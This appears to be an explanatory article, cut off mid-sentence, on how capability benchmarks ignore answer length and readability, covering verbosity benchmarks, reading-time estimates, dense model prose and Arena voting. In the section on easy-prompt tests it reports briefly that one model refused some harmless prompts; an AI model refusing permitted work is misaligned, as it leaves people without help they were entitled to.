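# Capability benchmarks and concise answers: how users weigh accuracy against length and directness in AI chatbots

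## What a benchmark score records and what an answer costs to read

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or office work, on which evaluators score an AI model for correct results. The score is usually a single number, such as the percentage of questions the model got right. Developers quote these numbers when they release a model, and buyers use them to choose the model behind a chatbot.

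Benchmark scores mostly don't measure how much the user has to read to get the answer. Two chatbots can be equally accurate while one gives the answer in its first sentence and the other gives it only after restating the question and adding background and caveats. Researchers have studied that difference through blind votes between pairs of answers, satisfaction ratings, comprehension tests and data from real products. Their findings conflict. The average voter prefers longer answers, but many daily users complain about length.

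The difference matters more as gaps in accuracy shrink. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the top models drew closer together during 2025 and that competition was shifting toward cost, reliability and usefulness. Someone choosing between two models a few points apart might reasonably take the lower-scoring one if its answers are easier to use, though that depends first on what the points measure.

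### From question to score

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests new models and publishes comparisons, describes its grading procedure in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One of its tests is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts answer correctly and most non-experts get wrong. For example, a question might have four options, of which C is correct.

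The evaluator sends the model a question, lettered options and an instruction to end its response with a line such as "Answer: C". The model may write only that line or put several paragraphs of derivation before it. A program then searches the response for the line, ignoring any bold or italic marks around it. If the line is missing, the program tries eight fallback patterns, such as a letter in a box or the words "answer is C". If a pattern matches more than once, the program takes the last match, so when a model corrects itself midway, the program scores the corrected answer. It records a 1 if the letter matches the answer key and a 0 if it doesn't. The benchmark score is the average of these marks.

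The scoring program extracts only the answer letter, so a one-line response and a 600-word response both earn one point if the letter is correct.

Open questions need a different method of extracting the answer, but the wording is still discarded at that step. HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems. The model must give an explanation, an answer and a confidence level. An LLM judge, a language model that grades in place of a person, then extracts the final answer and is instructed to assess only whether it matches the reference, so the explanation has no effect on the score.

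Even from the full responses, a researcher would learn little about ordinary use, because the prompt sets the format. This kind of grading also doesn't penalize length. Artificial Analysis lets non-reasoning models write up to 16,384 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and reasoning models write as much as their developers allow.

### What goes into a composite index

A composite index combines several benchmarks into one figure. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from November 2026, is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

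| Category | Test | Weight | What earns the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Files for a simulated business project: task success, analysis and presentation |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | The right changes in simulated office software |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | An answer about a long document that meets every criterion |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | A code change good enough for a project's maintainer to accept |
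| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Passing all the tests for a job done at a command line |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Passing all the tests for a research workflow |
| Science | CritPt (hard subset) | 10% | Correct solutions to research-level physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Correct facts (10%) and few false ones (5%) |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | A final answer that matches the reference |

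In five of the nine tests, which carry 55% of the weight, the model produces code, a formula, a number or a changed database, not the kind of reply a person would read in a chat. A high index score is good evidence that a model can do difficult technical work, but weaker evidence of how well a chatbot answers a question about tenancy law or a recipe.

The single figure also hides large differences between categories. Raschka's gallery of model profiles lists the open model Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0, made up of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. A reader who never writes code has little use for that total.

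Small differences between total scores can also come from changes in the grader. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models in August, scores rose slightly while the rankings stayed largely the same. Comparing one model's old total with another's new one could therefore misstate the gap between them by a point or so. Researchers have used votes to estimate how well such scores predict which model users choose.

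### Benchmarks that do grade communication

A few tests assess more than the final answer. IFBench contains 294 prompts with exact instructions on tasks such as counting, formatting and rearranging sentences, and a program checks whether the response complies, so it measures compliance with instructions more than readability. Artificial Analysis also runs it in a "loose" mode, in which the checker tries the response with and without its first and last lines, so a response that opens with a needless "Certainly, here you go" can still pass. The company dropped IFBench from its index in June 2026 but still runs the test on new models.

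HealthBench comes closer to what a user sees. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each with a list of criteria written by physicians, and an LLM judge checks the model's reply against every criterion. A longer reply has more chances to meet the criteria, so the headline score subtracts 2.99 percentage points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds the same amount for every 500 below. A 3,500-character reply loses about nine points. HealthBench Professional, a version with 525 conversations with clinicians, uses a lower rate of 1.47 points. Neither test counts toward the Intelligence Index.

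AA-Briefcase is the only benchmark in the index that scores presentation separately. LLM judges compare two models' submissions for the same task and pick the one presented more professionally. The submissions are business files, so a model could score well on presentation and still give rambling answers in conversation.

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* that most evaluation suites pay limited attention to verbosity, which is text beyond what the question needs. Their benchmark, YapBench, counts surplus characters on questions with short answers and leaves correctness to other tests. A program or a model grades all of these benchmarks, whereas tests in which people use the chatbot can also measure what those people understood.

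### Why a listener wants enough and no more

Extra material in an answer matters even when the right answer is there and the reader could ignore the rest. *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice's classic account of what people expect from each other in talk (1975), explains why. Grice treated conversation as a cooperative activity in which each party should contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. His two maxims of quantity are to be as informative as the purpose requires and to be no more informative than that. His maxims of manner call for clarity, and more specifically for avoiding obscurity and ambiguity, being brief and being orderly. Grice compared the demands of quantity to help with mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects to be handed four, "rather than two or six".

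Grice had doubts about the second maxim of quantity, which is not to give more information than required, because doing so might only waste time without breaking any rule of cooperation. He replied that surplus information can confuse hearers by raising side issues, and can mislead them because they assume the speaker had a reason for including it. The second problem is relevant to chatbots, which often add surplus information. If a user asks whether it is safe to take two common medicines together and the chatbot says yes, then adds a paragraph on liver failure, the user may well infer a personal risk that the chatbot never stated.

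The shortest answer is not necessarily the best. Grice thought a long-winded speaker deserved milder criticism than one who says something he believes to be false. An answer that leaves out a necessary condition also breaks his first maxim of quantity, however short it is. How much information an exchange requires depends on its purpose, so a student trying to follow a proof needs more than an engineer who wants the result. Conciseness, in this sense, means giving what the question needs in few words. Directness means putting the answer first, without preamble or needless caveats, and is closer to Grice's maxim to be orderly.

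### The price of a longer answer

Reading speed gives a rough estimate of the wasted time. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute on average. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. The 300 words a minute that many textbooks give as typical is too high.

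The following illustration uses invented models. Model L answers in 400 words and is right 94% of the time. Model S answers in 60 words and is right 90% of the time. The extra 340 words take 340 ÷ 238 = 1.43 minutes to read, or about 86 seconds. In return the reader gets four more right answers per hundred. Let V be the value of a right answer over a wrong one, in minutes of the reader's time. The longer answer pays when

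0.04 × V > 1.43, that is, when V > 36 minutes (approximately).

For the release year of a film, V is perhaps a minute or two, so the reader should prefer the weaker model. V may be many hours for a notice period in a contract, which makes 86 seconds of extra reading trivial. The table gives the break-even value of V for the same 340 extra words. This threshold depends heavily on the accuracy gap and somewhat less on reading speed.

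| Accuracy gap | 175 words a minute | 238 words a minute | 300 words a minute | 450 words a minute (skimming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 194 min | 143 min | 113 min | 76 min |
| 4 points | 49 min | 36 min | 28 min | 19 min |
| 10 points | 19 min | 14 min | 11 min | 8 min |

The last column accounts for skimming, because people do not read chatbot answers word by word. Its speed comes from Carver, an earlier reading researcher, who put skimming at 450 words a minute and scanning for a particular word at 650. Brysbaert accepts a difference between reading and scanning but finds no evidence for a series of reading speeds, so the column is a guess at how much time skimmers save. If a model puts its answer first, the reader can stop after one sentence, and the 400 words take far less than 86 seconds. However, readers for whom English is a second language are slower than average, and 60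 very dense words may take longer than 60 ordinary ones.

The sum also excludes time spent on follow-up questions. If three short answers in ten leave out something the user needs and lead to another two-minute exchange, the average saving falls from 86 seconds to 50, and the threshold drops to about 21 minutes.

Undetected errors matter most because they change V. If the reader spots a wrong answer at once and fixes it with a two-minute follow-up, V is about two minutes. The extra accuracy is then worth five seconds per question, and the short model is clearly better. If the reader doesn't notice the mistake and loses two hours by acting on it, the extra accuracy is worth almost five minutes per question, which clearly favors the long model. A longer answer may make mistakes easier to notice by showing the working, or harder to notice by surrounding them with more text.

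HealthBench's length adjustment gives a second, independent way to weigh length against score. At six characters a word, counting the space, the two answers run to about 2,400 and 360 characters. The shorter one would gain roughly 12 points on the longer under the main HealthBench rule and 6 under the professional one. Those points measure how much of a physician's checklist the reply covers, so they do not convert neatly into right and wrong answers. Still, under both rules, a difference of 340 words counts for more than four points.

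The calculation counts only the visible answer. Many models also produce reasoning first, which the product may hide or collapse. This reasoning adds waiting time and cost, but users don't have to read it, so a model's total token count is a poor guide to the length of its answers.

### Hard tasks and easy questions

The accuracy gap in such a calculation should come from the questions the user asks, but index scores come from much harder ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests leading models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The Google researchers kept an original only if at least three of four people solved it without tools. People answered the remaining originals correctly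 90.8% of the time.

The team ran each of 18 models six times on every prompt. The ordinary score is the share of single attempts that were correct. The stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly on four attempts each. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on the ordinary measure and 80.5% to 92.4% on the stricter one, where they averaged 85.8%.

Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97.8% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get sixteen in a row only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had that accuracy, had a strict score of 92.4% because its errors fell repeatedly on the same few prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 on the strict score. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time and half from prompts it got right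 on only some runs. A user who gets a good answer on one attempt cannot tell whether the next answer will also be good.

These results are linked to scores on hard tasks, but less closely than one might expect. Within each developer's range, the more capable models were generally more consistent, with some exceptions. Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8% against 80.5% for the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon, though their margins of error overlap. Claude Opus 5.5 fell behind the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, largely because it refused some harmless prompts. Because product tier is only a rough stand-in for benchmark rank, the study gives reason to distrust a small lead on hard problems as a guide to easy ones, but not to dismiss it.

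The figures also don't give error rates for everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of their trial models had failed, so the set is harder for models than a random sample of simple requests. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. Under the strict measure, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on families of text-only prompts and 64% to 89% on those with pictures. The text-only scores are the relevant ones for someone who types questions and reads replies.

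Hidden reasoning made a large difference on some of the text tasks. When the researchers turned Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort down from high to low, its strict score on arithmetic and symbol-handling tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on vision tasks barely changed. Carbon averaged 6,616 tokens of reasoning per prompt at high effort and 29 at low, none of which the user has to read. A model can therefore be consistent and still give a short visible answer, but the hidden reasoning takes time and computing. The amount needed varies widely between models, since Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at low effort as at its highest.

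The grading again left out things a reader would notice. The judge saw the response without the hidden reasoning and marked it right or wrong, so a mistaken answer that expressed doubt got the same zero as a confident one. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the cases they failed, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers did not label hedging in correct answers, so these data can't show whether the doubt was a useful warning or a habit. There were also 132 errors in simple text procedures, most of them made by the smallest models. In 42 of these, the working contained the right result but the final answer was different. A careful reader might have caught those, but only by reading the working.

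The top five models score within 2.2 points of each other on single attempts. For a 2.2-point gain in accuracy, reading the 340 extra words from the earlier illustration would be justified only if a right answer were worth more than about 65 minutes of the reader's time.

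## Measuring length, directness and ease of reading

The 340 extra words in that calculation are an invented figure. To find the real figure for a particular chatbot, an evaluator has to know how long each answer needed to be, because a word count doesn't distinguish padding from content. YapBench, the verbosity benchmark from January 2026, addresses this by setting a target length for every prompt.

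### Counting the surplus

Borisov and colleagues wrote 304 English prompts that a very short reply can satisfy. Sixty contain too little to act on, such as a row of dots, the word "help" or the number 42. The ideal reply to these is a request for clarification or a brief acknowledgment. Another 126 ask for a single fact, such as who wrote *1984*. The other 118 ask for one line of code or one command.

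For each prompt, the team also wrote a baseline, the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. The baseline for the question about *1984* is "George Orwell" (13 characters). The team cut each baseline until any further cut would have made it wrong or unclear. If they kept disagreeing about what was sufficient, they rewrote or dropped the prompt.

The score for one prompt is the number of characters beyond the baseline:

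YapScore = max(0, L − B)

L is the length of the visible answer and B is the length of the baseline. A reply shorter than the baseline scores 0. The count excludes formatting marks and, where the provider reports it separately, hidden reasoning.

In one of the paper's worked examples, the question is the freezing point of water in Celsius and the baseline answer is "0". A verbose reply gives 0 °C, converts it to Fahrenheit, specifies standard atmospheric pressure and adds that impurities or changes in pressure can shift the figure slightly. Borisov and colleagues count 147 characters in this reply and subtract the one-character baseline, for a score of 146. At six characters a word, that is about 24 surplus words, or six seconds of reading.

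Elsewhere the paper gives "0°C" as the baseline for almost the same question. With that three-character baseline, the score would barely change, to 144. A ratio would have fallen from 147 to 49, which is a good reason to subtract the baseline length rather than divide by it.

A model's YapIndex is the average of its median scores in the three categories. GPT-5's medians were 272.5 characters on unclear prompts, 8.5 on facts and 21 on code, so its YapIndex is 100.7. Because the index uses medians, a few very long replies can't dominate it, but it also doesn't show how often they occur.

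### What the models added

The researchers sent each prompt on its own, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). The results have 76 entries from 62 base models, because some ran both with and without reasoning. The table shows a selection of these entries, and its last column converts the index into reading time at 238 words a minute.

| Model | Unclear prompts | Facts | Code | YapIndex | Reading time |
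|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 | 1 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 | 4 s |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98 | 4 s |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 | 4 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285 | 12 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 231 | 125 | 643.5 | 333.2 | 14 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 | 23 s |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 | 60 s |

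GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest surplus of all. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, it replied only "Jupiter", while three newer models added diameters and comparisons with Earth. Newer models tended to add more, but the trend was weak. The correlation between release date and YapIndex was 0.21 across 57 models, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation.

A more capable model can also be more concise. Among Anthropic's three models in the table, Opus is the most capable and Haiku the least, yet Opus added less than a third as much text as Haiku. Turning on reasoning had no consistent effect on the amount of surplus text in the visible answer. Claude Opus 4.5's surplus barely changed, at 99.2, while DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 426 to 215 and Qwen Plus's rose from 267 to 800.

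Models with similar index scores can differ in ways that matter to users. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast are one point apart, but Grok typically added 263 characters to a simple fact, while Opus added 50.5. On unclear prompts, Opus added more than Grok. The facts column is therefore a better guide than the index for someone choosing a model for quick factual questions. Small gaps in rank also mean little. GLM-4.7 came fourth with 66.3, but its margin of error was about 41 characters.

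The surplus text costs very little money. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest extra cost of any model, at $2.71 per 1,000 prompts. Reading all of its surplus text on those prompts would take a person more than six hours, at 23 seconds per prompt.

### Where the benchmark stops

The main limitation of the YapIndex is that Borisov and colleagues picked prompts for which a short answer is best. A low score therefore shows that a model can stop when there is nothing more to say, but not that it will go on long enough when a user needs an explanation. A program that answered every question with one word would do extremely well. The researchers plan to add a control set of tasks that need detail, such as teaching and step-by-step instructions.

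The benchmark also doesn't check correctness, on the assumption that almost any model can answer these prompts. For example, one prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the wrong answer "Sydney" would score zero, the best possible score, because it is shorter than "Canberra".

Some baselines are matters of taste. Given the prompt "42", GPT-5.2 replied with a sentence about *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and an invitation to give more context. The benchmark counts most of that reply as surplus, but a user who typed the number as a joke might enjoy it. The research team judged what was sufficient and did not test the baselines on ordinary users. The published results also cover models from 2025 and earlier, tested without a system prompt, so they are a poor guide to how current consumer products behave.

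For questions with no one-line answer, a good human answer can serve as the baseline. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) compares model answers with accepted answers to questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to specify circuits. The study flagged 65.7% of the model answers as redundant, against 4.4% of the accepted ones. Even so, 49% of the model answers left out part of the accepted answer. Redundancy was worst for writing or debugging code and milder for conceptual questions.

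In the same comparison, the model answers were more readable for 58.3% of the questions and the accepted answers for 35.1%, so an answer can contain too much and still be easier to read.

A published "verbosity" figure may count all the tokens a model produces, not just those in the visible answer. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page ranks that model 72nd of 73 on verbosity because it produced 275 million output tokens on the company's index, against a median of 72.8 million.

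### Length, directness and density

The reply about freezing water was too long but direct, because it gave the answer in the first few words, so length and directness need separate measures. Density, the amount of content per word, needs a third. The table below compares three invented replies to the question "Can I run the backup while people are using the database?"

| Reply | Words | Words before the answer | Density |
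|---|---|---|---|
| Yes. The backup copies a snapshot, so people can keep working. | 11 | 0 | Low |
| Good question! Many people worry about running a backup during working hours. A backup copies your data to a safe place. Yours copies a snapshot, which is a picture of the data at one moment. So yes, people can keep working while it runs. | 44 | 36 | Low |
| Yes: snapshot-gated, so write-path lock contention never bites. | 8 | 0 | High |

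An evaluator who judged only by word count would prefer the third reply, which most people would find the hardest to understand. The second reply is slow but easy to understand, and it explains what a snapshot is, which some readers need. Cutting its first two sentences would make it shorter and more direct without making it denser.

The wording of the third reply is exaggerated, but programmers will recognize it. The computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes a style nicknamed "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude, in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*. Coding agents use technical expressions such as "gated on" and "load-bearing" to state fairly complicated relationships very concisely. Deng finds this surprisingly hard to understand for people who haven't spent much time with such agents, and he built a translator for it. Regular users learn to understand it at once,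 so density depends on the reader as well as the text. However, Deng's account is an expert's observation and includes no measurements.

### Features that make sentences hard to read

In October 2026, Clark, Martin and Mahowald counted how often AI models use features that earlier laboratory work had linked to difficulty in reading (*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, 2026).

The study included 14 models. Nine were large, recent models: four Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5), three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models from the Llama and Olmo families at different stages of training.

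The models wrote in three settings. In the chat setting, 12 models each held ten conversations on everyday topics, such as whether to take up the guitar at 40. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the user, and most conversations ran to 12 replies. In the coding setting, the nine large models each searched five software projects for bugs and discussed the fixes with a simulated owner. The researchers analyzed the messages to the owner but not the code. In the essay setting, each of the 14 models wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments, 980 in all.

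The researchers used seven measures. The examples come from the models' own replies.

| Measure | Example | Source of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inanimate subject with a verb that normally needs a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The literal reading fails, so the reader has to find another |
| Noun turned into a verb | "calendar it" | The reader may first take the word for a noun |
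| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which noun modifies which |
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | No word marks where the clause starts |
| Long distance between related words | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you" | The reader has to remember "guitar" until the verb arrives nine words later |
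| Word pairs absent from a reference collection | "verified red" | Unexpected words take longer to read |
| Improbable words, given the two before | "not really a gear trap" | Unexpected words take longer to read |

Most of these features also save words. "Calendar it" is shorter than "put it in your calendar", and writing that a problem "bites" lets the writer skip explaining what goes wrong. Clark and colleagues suspect that models use these features because they save words.

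### Comparisons with people and with paraphrases

The researchers first compared the models' writing with human writing, using film and television subtitles for chat, Stack Exchange posts for coding, and 2,934 high-scoring essays by American school students for essays. All nine large models used rare word sequences more often than the human writers did. They also more often used inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need living ones. In chat, most of the models also put related words further apart, stacked more nouns and used more object relative clauses without "that".

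This comparison is weaker than it looks because the results on rare word sequences and inanimate subjects come from the essays alone. For chat and coding, the researchers used the human texts to define what counts as rare, and they did not score those texts for inanimate subjects. The human writers behind the strongest claim were therefore students in grades 6 to 12, who would probably use plainer words than a model trained on much of the internet. Film dialogue is also an odd match for a written explanation of whether to rent or buy a home.

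The second comparison does not require matching topics. Clark and colleagues used NLLB-200, a translation model, to translate every sentence into Japanese and back into English, which changes the wording but keeps roughly the same content. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model that wrote the original could have made the same point without it.

In all three settings, almost all of the large models' texts had more rare word sequences than their round-trip versions. The same was largely true of nouns turned into verbs, inanimate subjects and object relatives without "that". Relative clauses that keep "that" were less common in the originals, which suggests the models tend to omit optional words. Stacked nouns and long distances between related words were more common in the originals for chat and coding, but not for essays. The effects were smaller overall in the essays, and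 the researchers speculate that long exchanges encourage compression.

Machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording whoever wrote the original, so some of the drop would probably occur with human text too. But among the small models, the Llama models and the basic version of Olmo showed little or no change in rare word sequences after the round trip, so translation alone can't explain the large changes elsewhere. The effect was larger in the Olmo model trained to follow instructions than in the basic one, and larger still in the reasoning version, which resembled the large commercial models. Later training is therefore a more likely cause than the text the models first learned from.

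### Longer answers with simpler sentences

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, while the study was under way. Opus 5.5 had lower values than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons (seven measures in each of three settings). In eight of the 19, the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The seven measures partly capture the same things, so these results are weaker evidence than 19 separate findings would be. The study also included only ten conversations and five coding sessions per model.

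Opus 5.5's answers were longer than the older model's, but their sentences were shorter. Arena, a site where users vote between pairs of AI answers, compared high-reasoning replies from the two models in August and September. 杨 (2026), in *AI 写作特征减少*, reports that the average answer grew from 453 words to 481, while the average sentence shrank from 12.14 words to 10.03. The older model therefore averaged about 37 sentences per answer and the newer one about 48. The newer model's answers take about seven seconds longer to read at average speed, but their sentences are probably easier. An evaluator who tracked only length would have rated the newer model as worse. Whether voters reward the extra words depends on how analysts treat length as a factor in votes.

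Opus 5.5's word choice is also closer to that of human writers than Opus 5's. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite of articles on 9,974 matched topics. Graphite's measure of the difference between a model's word use and that of human writers fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. Graphite also found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Opus 5.5 still uses at least twice as often as people do. The analysis measures resemblance to human writing, which doesn't necessarily make text easy to read.

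### How much time density costs

Clark and colleagues infer difficulty instead of testing readers. They rely on features that slowed readers or disrupted their processing in other people's experiments, which often used sentences written for the purpose. The links between these features and difficulty are well established but vary with context. The researchers note that object relatives are less of a problem when they are common, and "the job you hate" is an ordinary phrase that probably gives nobody trouble. The study shows that models use more of certain constructions, but not how much longer people took to read the text or how often they misunderstood it.

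In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra paraphrase 496 news articles without dropping any substantive content. They then made rough estimates of reading times using a model trained on recordings of people's eye movements.

| | Human article | AI rewrite | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 511.2 | 496.4 | −2.66% |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms | +1.57% |
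| Predicted total time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s | −1.19% |

The rewrites had fewer words, but each word took slightly longer to read, so readers saved less than half the expected time. The rewrites used longer words (5.25 characters on average, up from 4.95), a smaller share of common words and less repetition, which helps explain the slower reading. But the words were also easier to predict from the preceding text, which should have sped up reading and probably offset part of the slowdown.

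The predicted increase in reading time is small, at 3.5 milliseconds a word. The prediction model's typical error on a new text was 15 to 16 milliseconds a word, so it can't rank two articles this close, although an average over 496 pairs is more reliable. No one read these articles in an eye-tracking laboratory. News rewrites are much less compressed than a coding agent's summary, so these figures aren't enough to determine how long "Claudish" takes to read.

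Rewrites that cut more words tended to show a larger rise in time per word, with a correlation of −0.458 between the two changes. Some of this may come from the way averages work, since deleting a quick word such as "that" raises the average time of the remaining words even if the sentence is no harder. The correlation also doesn't establish whether pressure to be brief causes a change in style, which would require an experiment.

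### Training a model under a length penalty

Clark and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. Most of the training items had two acceptable sentences of slightly different length. For example, the model could write "the book the professor wrote" or "the book that the professor wrote".

The reward for each sentence was

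reward = correct − λ × tokens

where "correct" is 1 for a sentence that expresses the event properly in the required format and 0 otherwise, and λ is the penalty for each token. With λ at 0.03, a correct sentence of ten tokens earns 0.70 and one of eleven earns 0.67. The model received no instruction to be brief and no information about which words were optional.

Some runs had a second penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model's habits. The paper derives how far the preference should shift once training has fully settled. For two correct sentences that differ by Δ tokens, the log-odds of choosing the shorter one rise by λΔ/β. The runs with this restraint used β = 0.04. If the original model picks each version half the time and the difference is one token, the formula gives these probabilities for the shorter version:

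| λ | Rise in log-odds | Probability of the shorter version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 56% |
| 0.03 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 92% |

With β at zero, nothing in the formula limits the shift. The experiment was consistent with this: preference for the shorter version rose gradually in the restrained runs, but in every unrestrained run with a length penalty, the model ended up choosing the shorter version almost always. In the two training constructions with an optional "that", it did so more than 98% of the time. Without a length penalty, the final rate in the unrestrained runs was anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random starting point.

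People sometimes include the optional word "that" and sometimes drop it. They tend to include it when the words after it are hard to predict, which gives the listener some warning. A model that always drops "that" doesn't make this adjustment, even though its sentences are grammatical.

The habit also spread to constructions outside the training set, but not very far. The models dropped "that" more often in phrases such as "sure that the door was locked" and "so that we could follow along". Only one of four less closely related constructions shifted, and only in the unrestrained runs, where models came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house". The choice between active and passive sentences did not change.

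The experiment shows that a length penalty alone can change a model's grammar, and that the change can spread to similar constructions. It does not show that Anthropic or OpenAI produced dense prose this way. The researchers call it a proof of concept and had no access to the training of commercial models. Their model was tiny by current standards and wrote single sentences. The short versions it learned to prefer are normal English, unlike "verified red" or "calendar it". A larger experiment, with longer answers and real readers, would be needed to show that a length penalty produces text that people can't follow.

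The findings may also explain why one model can be long-winded in chat and terse in a coding session. Clark and colleagues note that earlier work found that training on human feedback rewards longer answers. They think compressed wording more likely comes from training that rewards verifiable results in mathematics and code, where nobody has to understand the wording. A developer who wants brevity therefore has reason to prefer methods that remove whole sentences over methods that penalize every token.

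### Scoring a sample of answers

An evaluator can check a chatbot's answers for length, directness and ease of reading in a day or two. The procedure below combines the methods above with simple counts and scores each property separately.

1. Collect 50 to 100 real questions from the people who will use the product, and sort them by type, such as quick facts, instructions and explanations. Run each candidate model with the system prompt it will have in use. Save the visible answers, remove the model names and shuffle the order.

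2. Mark correctness first and report it separately. A short wrong answer should get no credit for its length.

3. Score length. For quick facts, write the minimal sufficient answer before looking at any output, then count the words beyond it. For everything else, use a scale such as the one in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), where 0 is far too terse, 2 is right for the question and 4 is severely too long. Content matters on this scale and formatting doesn't, so a long answer to a complex question can still be a 2. Report the share of answers below 2 and the share above 2. An average would hide the problem, because a model that alternates between 0 and 4 also averages 2.

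4. Score directness by counting the words before the answer. Asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek V3.2 opened with a four-word compliment and reached the name "Alexander Fleming" after 15 words, then continued for several paragraphs. That reply is only mildly indirect, and length is its real problem. For a question that needs a condition, such as "yes, if you signed after March", count the words up to the end of the condition. If the honest answer is that the model needs more information, count the words before it asks.

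5. Score density in two ways. Record the average sentence length, and count stacks of three or more nouns and terms the intended reader wouldn't know, per 100 words. Then give a subset of the answers to people like the intended users. Time one reading and ask each person to state the answer in their own words without looking back. The counts are cheap, but only the reading test shows whether the text is hard for these readers. Don't give the same person two answers to the same question, because the first will make the second easier.

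6. Have two people score at least 20 of the answers independently and discuss the disagreements before continuing. An LLM judge can do the rest if it agrees with them. In the self-modeling paper, a model acting as judge marked extra context as too long in an answer that the reference label rated as right, so the check is worth the time.

Comparing the models question by question shows whether a difference in averages comes from a few very long answers. A table with a row for each type of question can list correctness, surplus length, words before the answer and the reading test result in separate columns. If a model does worse only on words before the answer, asking it to put the answer first may fix the problem. If a model's answers are short and direct but readers can't restate them, it needs to use more words. Signs of confusion in real conversations, such as users asking what an answer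 meant, can later show whether the sample missed anything.

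## Collecting user votes and separating style from content

The voting site Arena records which answers users prefer, something an evaluator can't learn by counting surplus words or timing readers. Arena grew out of a doctoral research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Its text ranking of November 22 was based on 9,241,799 votes covering 427 models (Arena, 2026).

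### How Arena collects a vote

A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names right after the vote, and votes cast once the names are visible don't count toward the ranking. The site then draws a new pair of models, even if the user stays in the same chat.

A voter can also call a tie or reject both answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* is a set of 128,287 such comparisons, in which people judged replies to their own prompts. These voters know what they wanted from the answer, while a hired grader would have to guess. But people often ask questions because they don't know the answer, so many can't tell whether the reply is right.

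Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a filter that caps the number of votes counted for the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. Another filter drops conversations in which the user tried to make a model identify itself (under 4%). Since September 2025, Arena has also removed users with statistically odd voting patterns.

In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats. It interrupts a tenth of these chats with a battle between two randomly chosen models. The prompts in these battles tend to be longer and harder. Arena found two new biases in the votes, one toward the answer on the left and one toward models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, and it corrects for both.

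A model needs at least 1,000 votes to enter the ranking, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). The same policy lets developers test several unreleased variants privately, so they can release the one whose style voters like best.

### Turning votes into a score

A simple win percentage would mislead, because models meet different opponents. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by giving each model a positive strength, s, and assuming that

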